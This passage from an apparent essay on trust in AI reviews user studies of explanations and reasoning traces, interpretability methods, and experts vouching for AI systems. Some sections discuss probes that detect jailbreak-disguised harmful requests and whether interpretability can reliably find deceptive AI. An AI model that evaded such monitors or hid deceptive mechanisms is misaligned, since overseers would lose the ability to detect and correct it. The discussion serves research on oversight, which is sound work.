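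Overall accuracy was similar, at 86% with the full article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. That hides a large difference in how people treated wrong entries. Let *r* be the share of right entries that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones. Then

share accepted = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

share judged correctly = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

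Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *w* = (share accepted − share judged correctly + 0.3) / 0.6. People who saw the explanation accepted 86.5% of all entries and judged 80.8% correctly, so *w* was about 60%.

| What people saw | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted | Average time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three matching paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
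| Language model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

People accepted right entries more often than wrong ones, by about 65 points with either the article or the paragraphs and by less than 40 with the explanation. Those who saw the paragraphs were more suspicious of all entries, while those who saw the explanation accepted nearly all the right entries and most of the wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues found that the type of support made little difference for simple entries, such as a place name, but much more for lists and summaries, which are harder to check.

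The researchers were partly responsible for the participants' mistake. They told the explanation group, "A different AI will check the answer", but had asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to wrong entries anyway. People who think they have a second opinion have a fairly good reason to accept an entry it supports. Commercial products can mislead people in the same way if they present a justification as a check.

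The explanation group also rated its trust in the AI that had filled in the table higher, at an average of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, although the AI was the same. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more entries, concluded that the AI was accurate, and so trusted it more. If so, they based their trust on a record of accuracy that partly reflected their own decisions to accept entries.

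Warren and colleagues found no such harm when people had the evidence as well. They gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, and asked them to either use each verdict or do more research. Participants could click to open two evidence documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and some saw neither.

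| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Differences in how people used the verdicts were too small to distinguish from chance. People with explanations opened less of the evidence, but this didn't noticeably hurt their decisions. Some also checked the explanation against the documents, and one said that reading it sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic. However, the researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess which documents were reliable, with several treating the mere presence of statistics as a good sign.

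### Five ways to present an answer

None of these experiments showed people a reasoning trace, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a fixed fee plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

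Five groups of 25 people saw the question and DeepSeek-R1's answer. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full trace, another model's summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the explanations and arguments from the question and answer alone.

Palod and colleagues report each group's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and its recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

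recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%.

| What people saw besides the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Answer and full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
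| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

(Another table in the paper gives these acceptance rates directly, with differences of up to about 1.5 points.)

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments on both sides, while people who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by 2. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The description fits one-sided explanations better, since they produced the highest acceptance of wrong answers, but even they raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong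 ones.

The researchers also claim in the paper's introduction that traces significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the trace.

The comparison between groups is also quite uncertain. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so two groups have to differ by roughly 13 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the real threshold is higher. The main text reports no significance tests. The trace's effect on right answers is just over 13 points, but its effect on wrong answers and the 6-point improvement from arguments on both sides are smaller than that.

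After each answer, the researchers also asked whether the reasoning had helped people understand how the model reached it, and the responses give better support for their worry. People who saw the trace accepted the answer 87% of the time when they said yes and 36% of the time when they said no. The paper's figures imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and 44% in the second. So people treated a sense of having followed the reasoning as strong evidence that the answer was right, though it was only weak evidence.

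People were also poor judges of which text came from the model's own process. They said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with only 56.5% for the trace, even though the explanation came from a different model that had never seen DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This resembles the illusion Rozenblit and Keil described, except that here another model's tidy account produced the feeling of understanding.

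Which format worked best also varied with how much people knew. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with the answer alone (80% correct, against 64% with the trace). Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with arguments on both sides (64%, against 47% with the answer alone). Those who couldn't solve it did slightly better with the trace (59%) than with arguments on both sides (57%). These subgroups are small, so the ranking within each could easily change in another experiment.

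The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and people accept the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the experiment. With the trace, they would accept 684 right answers and reject 45 wrong ones, making 729 correct judgements. With arguments on both sides, they would make only 662, because they would reject more right answers. But they would accept 47 wrong answers instead of 55, which could matter more if mistakes have serious consequences. Someone who accepted every answer would make 900 correct judgements, which is why Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their experiment wrong.

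In a 2024 fact-checking experiment, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that people relied too much on a language model's explanations when these were wrong. Asking the model to argue both sides reduced this overreliance, but people who saw both sides did not do significantly better than people who used search results.

### Missing steps and a confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when a model's reasoning goes wrong. They used 800 participants and 400 moral scenarios, each made up of a picture and a short text. Every participant saw one scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inserting a detail that wasn't in the picture or text.

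| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

People trust a system less when they notice flaws in its reasoning. Trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, but hardly at all when a step was missing. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who noticed the error rated their trust at 2.0 on average, while those who missed it rated it at 3.1, nearly the same as the rating for intact reasoning.

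Readers had trouble spotting missing steps because they had to notice something that wasn't there. In moral reasoning, some may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. This difficulty makes the results of the hint tests more worrying, because a trace that leaves out the hint that changed the answer is also missing a step, and its reader doesn't even have the complete version to compare it with.

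Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Some explanations used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and others used "definitely" and "it is evident that". Readers reported errors in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Their trust ratings were almost the same in all three cases, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the effect. People in the experiment had to answer a direct question about errors before they gave any ratings, so readers probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use, where nobody asks.

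### Does reasoning that looks human invite deference?

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of why reasoning traces might affect trust. A trace reads like someone thinking aloud, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering". This encourages readers to see the model as something that reasons, and so as something they could hand decisions to. To defer to it, they must also believe that it knows better than they do, which the reputation of AI encourages. People may then generalise from one task that the model does well to others that it doesn't.

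The paper is a conceptual argument, and Lack and colleagues say that a trace doesn't necessarily increase deference. The experimental results support that caution. In Palod and colleagues' study, traces raised acceptance mostly when the answer was right, and readers found them the least helpful of the four kinds of explanation. A raw trace full of false starts may look too untidy to impress readers. A short summary looks more like an expert's reasoning, but in that study it affected acceptance less than the full trace did.

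Lack and colleagues are more convincing about feedback. They compare a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. Anyone can check the prediction against the clock and, after a few loads, know how far to trust it. A user can't check a chatbot's summary of a document this way without opening the document. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the source. A user who never checks has no record of the chatbot's accuracy to correct the impression that its reasoning gave her.

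Some people question chatbots' answers in real conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In about 29% of replies to a checkable answer, the user asked for evidence or disputed the answer. Visible reasoning was associated with relatively more disputes in one collection and relatively more requests for evidence in the other. These associations don't show that visible reasoning causes people to question answers. The collections also contain different users and models, and the records don't show whether people checked an answer elsewhere.

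The same data suggest why users often need to ask for evidence. About 32% of answers referred to research, experts or another outside authority, and 1.3% contained a web address. In a small check, the software that detected these references was wrong about a third of the time, so the 32% may be nearer 21%. Kim's participants relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources, but most users in this data saw at most a mention of one.

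Reasoning traces can be very long, but better presentation can make them easier to read. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, cite one small model whose traces averaged more than 15,000 word fragments on mathematical questions. They turned traces into two kinds of diagram, and 18 people summarised the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort from the diagrams than from the raw text. The experiment measured comprehension rather than trust, and the researchers don't claim that the trace matches the model's computation. A clear diagram might help readers find a faulty step, or it might strengthen a false impression that they know what the network did.

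### Lower trust without different behaviour

Giving people more evidence may make them more sceptical without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a tool that splits a language model's answer into claims and matches each one with claims and evidence from the source papers. It marks claims that no paper supports and points in the papers that the answer omits. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited 300-word drafts about Mars exploration written by a language model, using this tool for one task and an ordinary interface with clickable citations for another.

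Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with the new tool and 4.22 with the ordinary interface. But participants edited the drafts about equally, averaging 0.75 and 0.73 respectively on a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also changed less of its text, but this relationship disappeared with the new tool.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this mainly to the effort involved. Participants had about twenty minutes for each task, the system was slow, and they found the new tool harder to use. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This illustrates Lee and See's distinction between attitude and behaviour, since circumstances can keep an attitude from affecting what people do.

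The measure of reliance is also crude. A researcher who checks a draft and finds it accurate should leave it alone, but she would then seem to rely on the model more than one who rewrites a correct sentence in her own style. Nobody checked whether the final drafts contained fewer errors, so the experiment can't show whether the lower trust was more appropriate or whether people should have edited more. Some of the fall in trust may come from annoyance with a cluttered, slow interface.

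### When an explanation helps people tell right from wrong

In 2024, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, if an AI says that a maze has an exit on the left and draws the path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in five studies with 731 people, published in 2023. How often people accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

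An explanation of a language model's answer is rarely a line through a maze. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and writes a convincing justification for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A reader who finds a justification convincing should raise her estimate that the answer is right only to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 72%.

Now suppose she sees a passage from the source instead, and such passages appear to support 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Her estimate should rise to 91%. The passage is more useful evidence because passages usually don't appear to support wrong answers.

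This explains much of the mixed results. A model asked to justify an answer will usually find an argument for a wrong one, so readers with nothing else to go on accept more answers, both right and wrong. Contradictions in Kim's explanations, and source paragraphs that didn't match the entry in Irons and colleagues' tables, were more common when the answer was wrong, so they gave readers a sign of error. Reasoning traces might do the same if models hesitate or repeat themselves more often before giving a wrong answer. That would fit the finding that people who saw DeepSeek-R1's traces were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

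Arguments against an answer can help readers judge it only if they are stronger when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Palod and colleagues give an example in which the answer was right. The argument against it listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a quantity, but didn't show that the model had made any of them. A reader who notices this can discount the argument, but a nervous reader may reject the right answer.

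Some readers can't see certain differences between explanations, however the product displays them. A patient can open the medical paper that a chatbot cites and still be unable to tell whether the trial applies to her, so she may find a link and a fluent paragraph equally convincing. Her doctor could use the link to find out that the trial excluded people her age, but he couldn't learn this from the paragraph if the model had left it out.

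## How far can interpretability research reveal a network's process?

A link to a clinical trial can help a doctor catch a chatbot's wrong answer, but it doesn't show how the model produced that answer. Finding that out requires studying the network itself, as interpretability researchers do. They examine its weights and its activations, which are the numbers its units produce on the way from input to output.

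### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads some property off a network's activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to a language model:

1. They collected about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests, and disguised some with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals.
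2. They ran the model on each request and recorded the activations at one layer.
3. They fitted one weight to each activation, so that the weighted sum came out high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
4. They tested the probe on 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks it had not met in training.

The probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, so they could serve as alarms that take little compute. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may not use it. Suppose a unit in Ana's network has a weight of 1 on the level and 0 on the minutes. On ordinary mornings the level is always 8 times the minutes, so a probe trained on the plant's logs could recover the minutes perfectly from that unit, even though the unit does not use them.

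To find out what a network uses, researchers set some activations to zero, or replace them with activations recorded from another input, and let the rest of the network run. If the output changes as they expected, that is evidence that those activations matter in the way they supposed. This is the same test as changing 340 to 350 in a reasoning trace, applied to the network's internal numbers instead of its text.

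### Splitting activations into features

Researchers can rarely interpret a language model by looking at its units one at a time, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the patterns. It approximates each list of activations **x** as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

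**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a pattern called a feature, and its *z* is how strongly that feature is active. Most *z* values are zero at any moment. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *z* values. Researchers or a language model then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In early work, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

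The penalty influences what researchers find. For example, a layer with two units might have a dictionary of three patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activations (0.71, 0.71) equal the third pattern alone, with a total *z* of 1, or the first two together, with a total of 1.42. The autoencoder will use the third pattern because the penalty is lower, even though the network might be combining two separate concepts.

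### A small network that researchers understood

The best example of understanding a network's process comes from one that does clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts again after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those sums and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the rest correctly, a delayed improvement called grokking.

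Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method it had learned:

1. It turns each number into an angle, as if a clock hand moved *k*/113 of a full turn for each unit. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, the number *a* becomes sin(*wa*) and cos(*wa*).
2. It adds the two angles with the identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
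3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores, giving some more weight than others.

More than one hand is needed because a single hand can score a wrong answer almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50, the hand with *k* = 14 gives the right answer, 37, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 45 a score of 0.998, since 45 is eight steps past 37 and eight steps of that hand make almost exactly one full turn. The hand with *k* = 35 gives 45 a score of −0.99, so the two together rule it out.

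The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A formula with a single frequency could describe 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer well. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, its error rose sharply. When they removed everything else and kept those five, its error fell by 70%, so the parts their account left out had been slightly harming the network's performance.

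Someone who follows the trigonometry can predict the effect of damage to this network, much as Ana could predict the effect of a stuck sensor. The intact network gets nearly every sum right, so there is little else to predict. A better illustration is the five-digit adder that Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. According to *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), it failed on rare sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry has to pass through four digits in a row. Anyone who knows this can predict other sums it will probably get wrong, such as 44,445 + 55,555.

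These results don't transfer easily to other networks, even tiny ones. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that different training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same clock arithmetic.

*The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 workshop paper, finds that networks that multiply on a clock do so by turning multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock. The method had seemed obscure because researchers were looking for patterns that suit addition, and it became much easier to read when they changed the mathematics they were using. Some opacity may therefore come from the tools, and better tools would remove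 it.

### Tracing a language model's steps

Nanda and colleagues did much of their analysis by hand, which would be hopeless for a model with billions of weights. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a partly automated method called circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time:

1. They trained a replacement model, whose 30 million features imitate part of the original network.
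2. They ran it on a single prompt and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between its activations and the original's.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output, drew the result as a graph, deleted the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.
4. They tested the graph by suppressing or swapping groups of features in the original model.

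The model answered "Austin" when asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside them. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step was real, because the shortcut alone gives no reason to expect that answer.

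The model's method for 36 + 59 was less familiar. Some features estimated the sum at about 92. Others detected that the numbers ended in 6 and 9 and retrieved the fact that their sum must end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced this longer prompt and found the same features at work.

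Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to add by training on examples until its answers were right, and it learned to describe addition from text in which people explain how they add.

The tracing supports predictions as well as an explanation. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model gave 1998 instead.

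In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark give a rather different account of three other language models. They found that these models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotating it, much as the clock-arithmetic network does. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different models and methods of analysis, but neither necessarily describes the chatbot a particular reader uses.

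### What tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they present in the paper are successes, and even in those they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the gaps come from the replacement model. Nobody can interpret its error nodes, which may contain whatever matters most. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from earlier words to later ones. When the prompt asked in French for the opposite of "small", a crucial step seemed to work by changing attention, so the graph could not show it.

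Interventions don't always settle how the network works either. The researchers hold some activations fixed during an experiment, which guarantees that certain effects will agree with the graph, so they rely mostly on changes in the model's final output. To make the model produce a synonym instead of an opposite, they had to push the synonym features to about six times their normal strength. This shows that the features can control the output, but it is weaker evidence about what they do at normal strength.

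### Would a random network give the same features?

Saliency maps sometimes looked convincing even for networks with scrambled weights, and researchers have since run a similar test on sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to trained language models and to copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the text that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained networks'.

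The descriptions may still be correct. A random network can keep one word distinct from another, so the label "the word Tuesday" may accurately describe one of its features, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those of trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A high average score can't distinguish these two situations.

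In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known patterns, so that they could check which patterns the autoencoders found. In their more realistic setting, three of the four types recovered 7% to 9% of the patterns, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, because they found the patterns that occurred most often. This bias would be worst for Ana, since a mechanism that matters only when a sensor sticks is rare.

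They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Some of the restricted versions could still move a fair way from their starting values, so they weren't purely random. Even so, good scores on these measures are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

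### Useful features and true ones

Smith and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler tools couldn't. They compared their probes for harmful requests with classifiers that used only autoencoder features, which they hoped would ignore irrelevant details and so cope better with new jailbreaks. A single feature did badly even on the training set. About 20 features together did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

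*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found no consistent advantage over simple baselines. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers admit that they repeatedly believed promising results, only to see the improvement vanish when they tried harder to find a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept the method as a tool, which had helped them notice, for example, that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting.

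Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better classifier, because classifiers may not work better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a clear gap in performance suggests the autoencoder's features had missed the right concept.

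Marks is right that a weak classifier doesn't prove the features false. But Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features, and it did significantly worse on the unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information about harmful intent, so there is reason to doubt that its features give a complete account of the model. The successful probe gives no account of the model either. It reliably flags harmful requests, so a user who trusts it is relying on evidence of performance.

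### Can interpretability deliver high reliability?

Neel Nanda, who led the work on clock arithmetic and later ran DeepMind's interpretability team, has become one of the main sceptics of the field's larger hopes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he doubts that current approaches, with or without interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. He still wants researchers to invest in interpretability as one of several defences. That year he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

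One difficulty is that finding nothing is weak evidence, just as it is when a reasoning trace doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a method detects a hidden mechanism in a quarter of the models that have one and never raises a false alarm. If 10% of models have such a mechanism, a clean result lowers the probability for a particular model only to

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7%.

If the same method found a problem, that result would be conclusive. Interpretability can therefore be useful for finding problems long before it can be used to certify that there are none.

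Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. He argues that companies don't use AI for many high-stakes financial and safety-critical tasks because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that looking inside models might make it possible to block jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one by one. Nanda doesn't deny that this would be useful, but in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's shift from complete reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress with today's models.

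The two positions are compatible if the aim is to improve the odds of catching a fault, but they conflict if a hospital or a bank needs a guarantee. On whether interpretability can provide that guarantee, the evidence so far favours Nanda.

### Words the model might say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation pattern into a ranked list of words that the pattern would tend to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the network's final state at that point in the text and at later ones, then averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The lens applies this average to a new set of activations, followed by the model's normal output step, to rank the words.

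The averaging picks out words the model is generally ready to use, whether or not they appear in its answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done". On other prompts, the lens indicated that the model had noticed a bug in some code or a suspicious search result.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They also tested a risky prediction about new cases. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then training it to give ethical reflections when interrupted should change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Its behaviour did improve, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

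The comparison with a "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of conscious access. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) respond to the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues, who revised their report partly in answer to the pair's questions, take no position on whether the model has experiences, and predictions about its behaviour don't depend on the answer.

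In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and it misses most of the model's features. It also produces words without grammar, so if "trick" appears, the model might be planning a trick or suspecting one in a document, and the reader has to use the context or an intervention to find out which. Still, the lens could help where written reasoning is short or missing, as in many of GPT-6 Astra's traces.

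### Who gains real process information?

Whether a finding passes the three tests for real process information (truth, understanding and prediction) depends on who has it and what they want to predict.

| Finding | Who can use it | What it helps them predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation method in the clock-arithmetic network | People comfortable with trigonometry | The effect of removing a frequency |
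| Weakness on long carries in the five-digit adder | Anyone who can add | Which sums it will probably get wrong |
| Parallel paths for 36 + 59 | Researchers with access to the model's activations | The effect of swapping a feature |
| Word lists from the Jacobian lens | Trained readers with access to the activations | Some of what the model is working with but hasn't written |

The last two rows depend on access to the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on its website, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, and anyone with the weights and some skill can do the same. Outsiders studying Claude rely mostly on what Anthropic publishes, and an explanation of one version may not hold for the next.

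Ordinary users can still benefit from this research. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that the language models they studied add from left to right, looking only one digit ahead for a carry. With two numbers, the next column leaves the carry in doubt only if its digits sum to 9, which happens in one column in ten. With four numbers, the carry into that column can be as large as 3, so sums ending in 7, 8 or 9 all leave doubt, which happens in three columns in ten. Someone who knows this can expect such a model to make more mistakes adding a list of expenses than adding two numbers, and can ask it to run code instead.

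Ana needs even less. If a researcher established that her network opens the valve by the clock and ignores the level, she could easily understand that finding and use it to predict the effect of a stuck sensor or a faster pump. The methods that worked on clock arithmetic might well produce such a finding for a controller of modest size, but none of them can yet do the same for a language model answering questions about tax law.

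## Can a user trust a system because experts understand it?

Suppose an independent engineer, Carla, finds out that Ana's network relies on the clock. If she tells Ana, Ana's trust has a process basis again. But inspectors rarely explain a machine to everyone who depends on it, so Carla is more likely to send the plant a certificate stating that the controller is safe. If Ana then trusts the controller because Carla has examined how it works, Ana is relying on *delegated understanding*.

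Nearly everyone trusts medicines, bridges and aircraft because experts understand them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that no one has the time or ability to master every subject, so people depend on the testimony and expertise of others. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence.

### What the user has to trust

Carla's certificate is a good reason to trust the controller only if four things are true. She must be competent to analyse networks. She must have had access to the weights of the version that the plant installed. She must be honest. She must report clearly enough that Ana doesn't read "safe with the present pump" as "safe". If each condition has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If one is false, the controller might still be safe, but the certificate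 would no longer be a good reason to think so.

Ana's trust is now partly trust in a person, Carla, and it can rest on all three of Lee and See's bases. How Carla's earlier certificates turned out is a performance basis, how she carries out an inspection is a process basis, and whom she works for is a purpose basis. Mayer and colleagues' terms fit Carla even better because, unlike a controller, she has a character. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in a human adviser with a questionnaire covering expertise, integrity and benevolence.

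Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, separate trust in a model from trust in the institution behind it, and discuss only the first. The separation is useful because Ana can trust Carla completely and still doubt the controller, for example if she suspects the supplier has retrained it since the inspection. But any trust she has in the controller's workings depends on her trust in Carla, so an account of delegated understanding has to cover both kinds of trust.

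### Reasons that someone else has

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig noticed that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. If a layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson has a good reason to believe it too. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because an amateur's reasoning would be worse than the expert's.

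Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he argued that this dependence makes an expert's character part of the evidence. The expert must be truthful, competent and conscientious, and must know the limits of her knowledge. If Carla's methods can't detect a problem with drifting sensors and she doesn't realise this, she may honestly certify the controller and still mislead Ana.

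Ana has a harder problem if a second inspector disagrees with Carla. Alvin Goldman, whose reliabilism Durán and Formanek adapted, considered this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- **The experts' arguments.** Ana can't check the mathematics, but she may notice that one inspector answers the other's objections and the other inspector doesn't.
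- **Agreement from other experts.**
- **Judgments by people who assess experts,** such as universities and professional bodies.
- **Interests and biases,** such as a fee from the supplier.
- **Track records.**

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if the experts are not independent. Suppose that half of all controllers are sound, and that an inspector approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. One approval raises the chance that a controller is sound from 50% to 75%, and a second, independent approval raises it to 90%. If the second inspector just trusted the first one's report, the chance stays at 75%. Two research groups that study a network with the same kind of sparse autoencoder fall between these two cases, because they may miss the same things.

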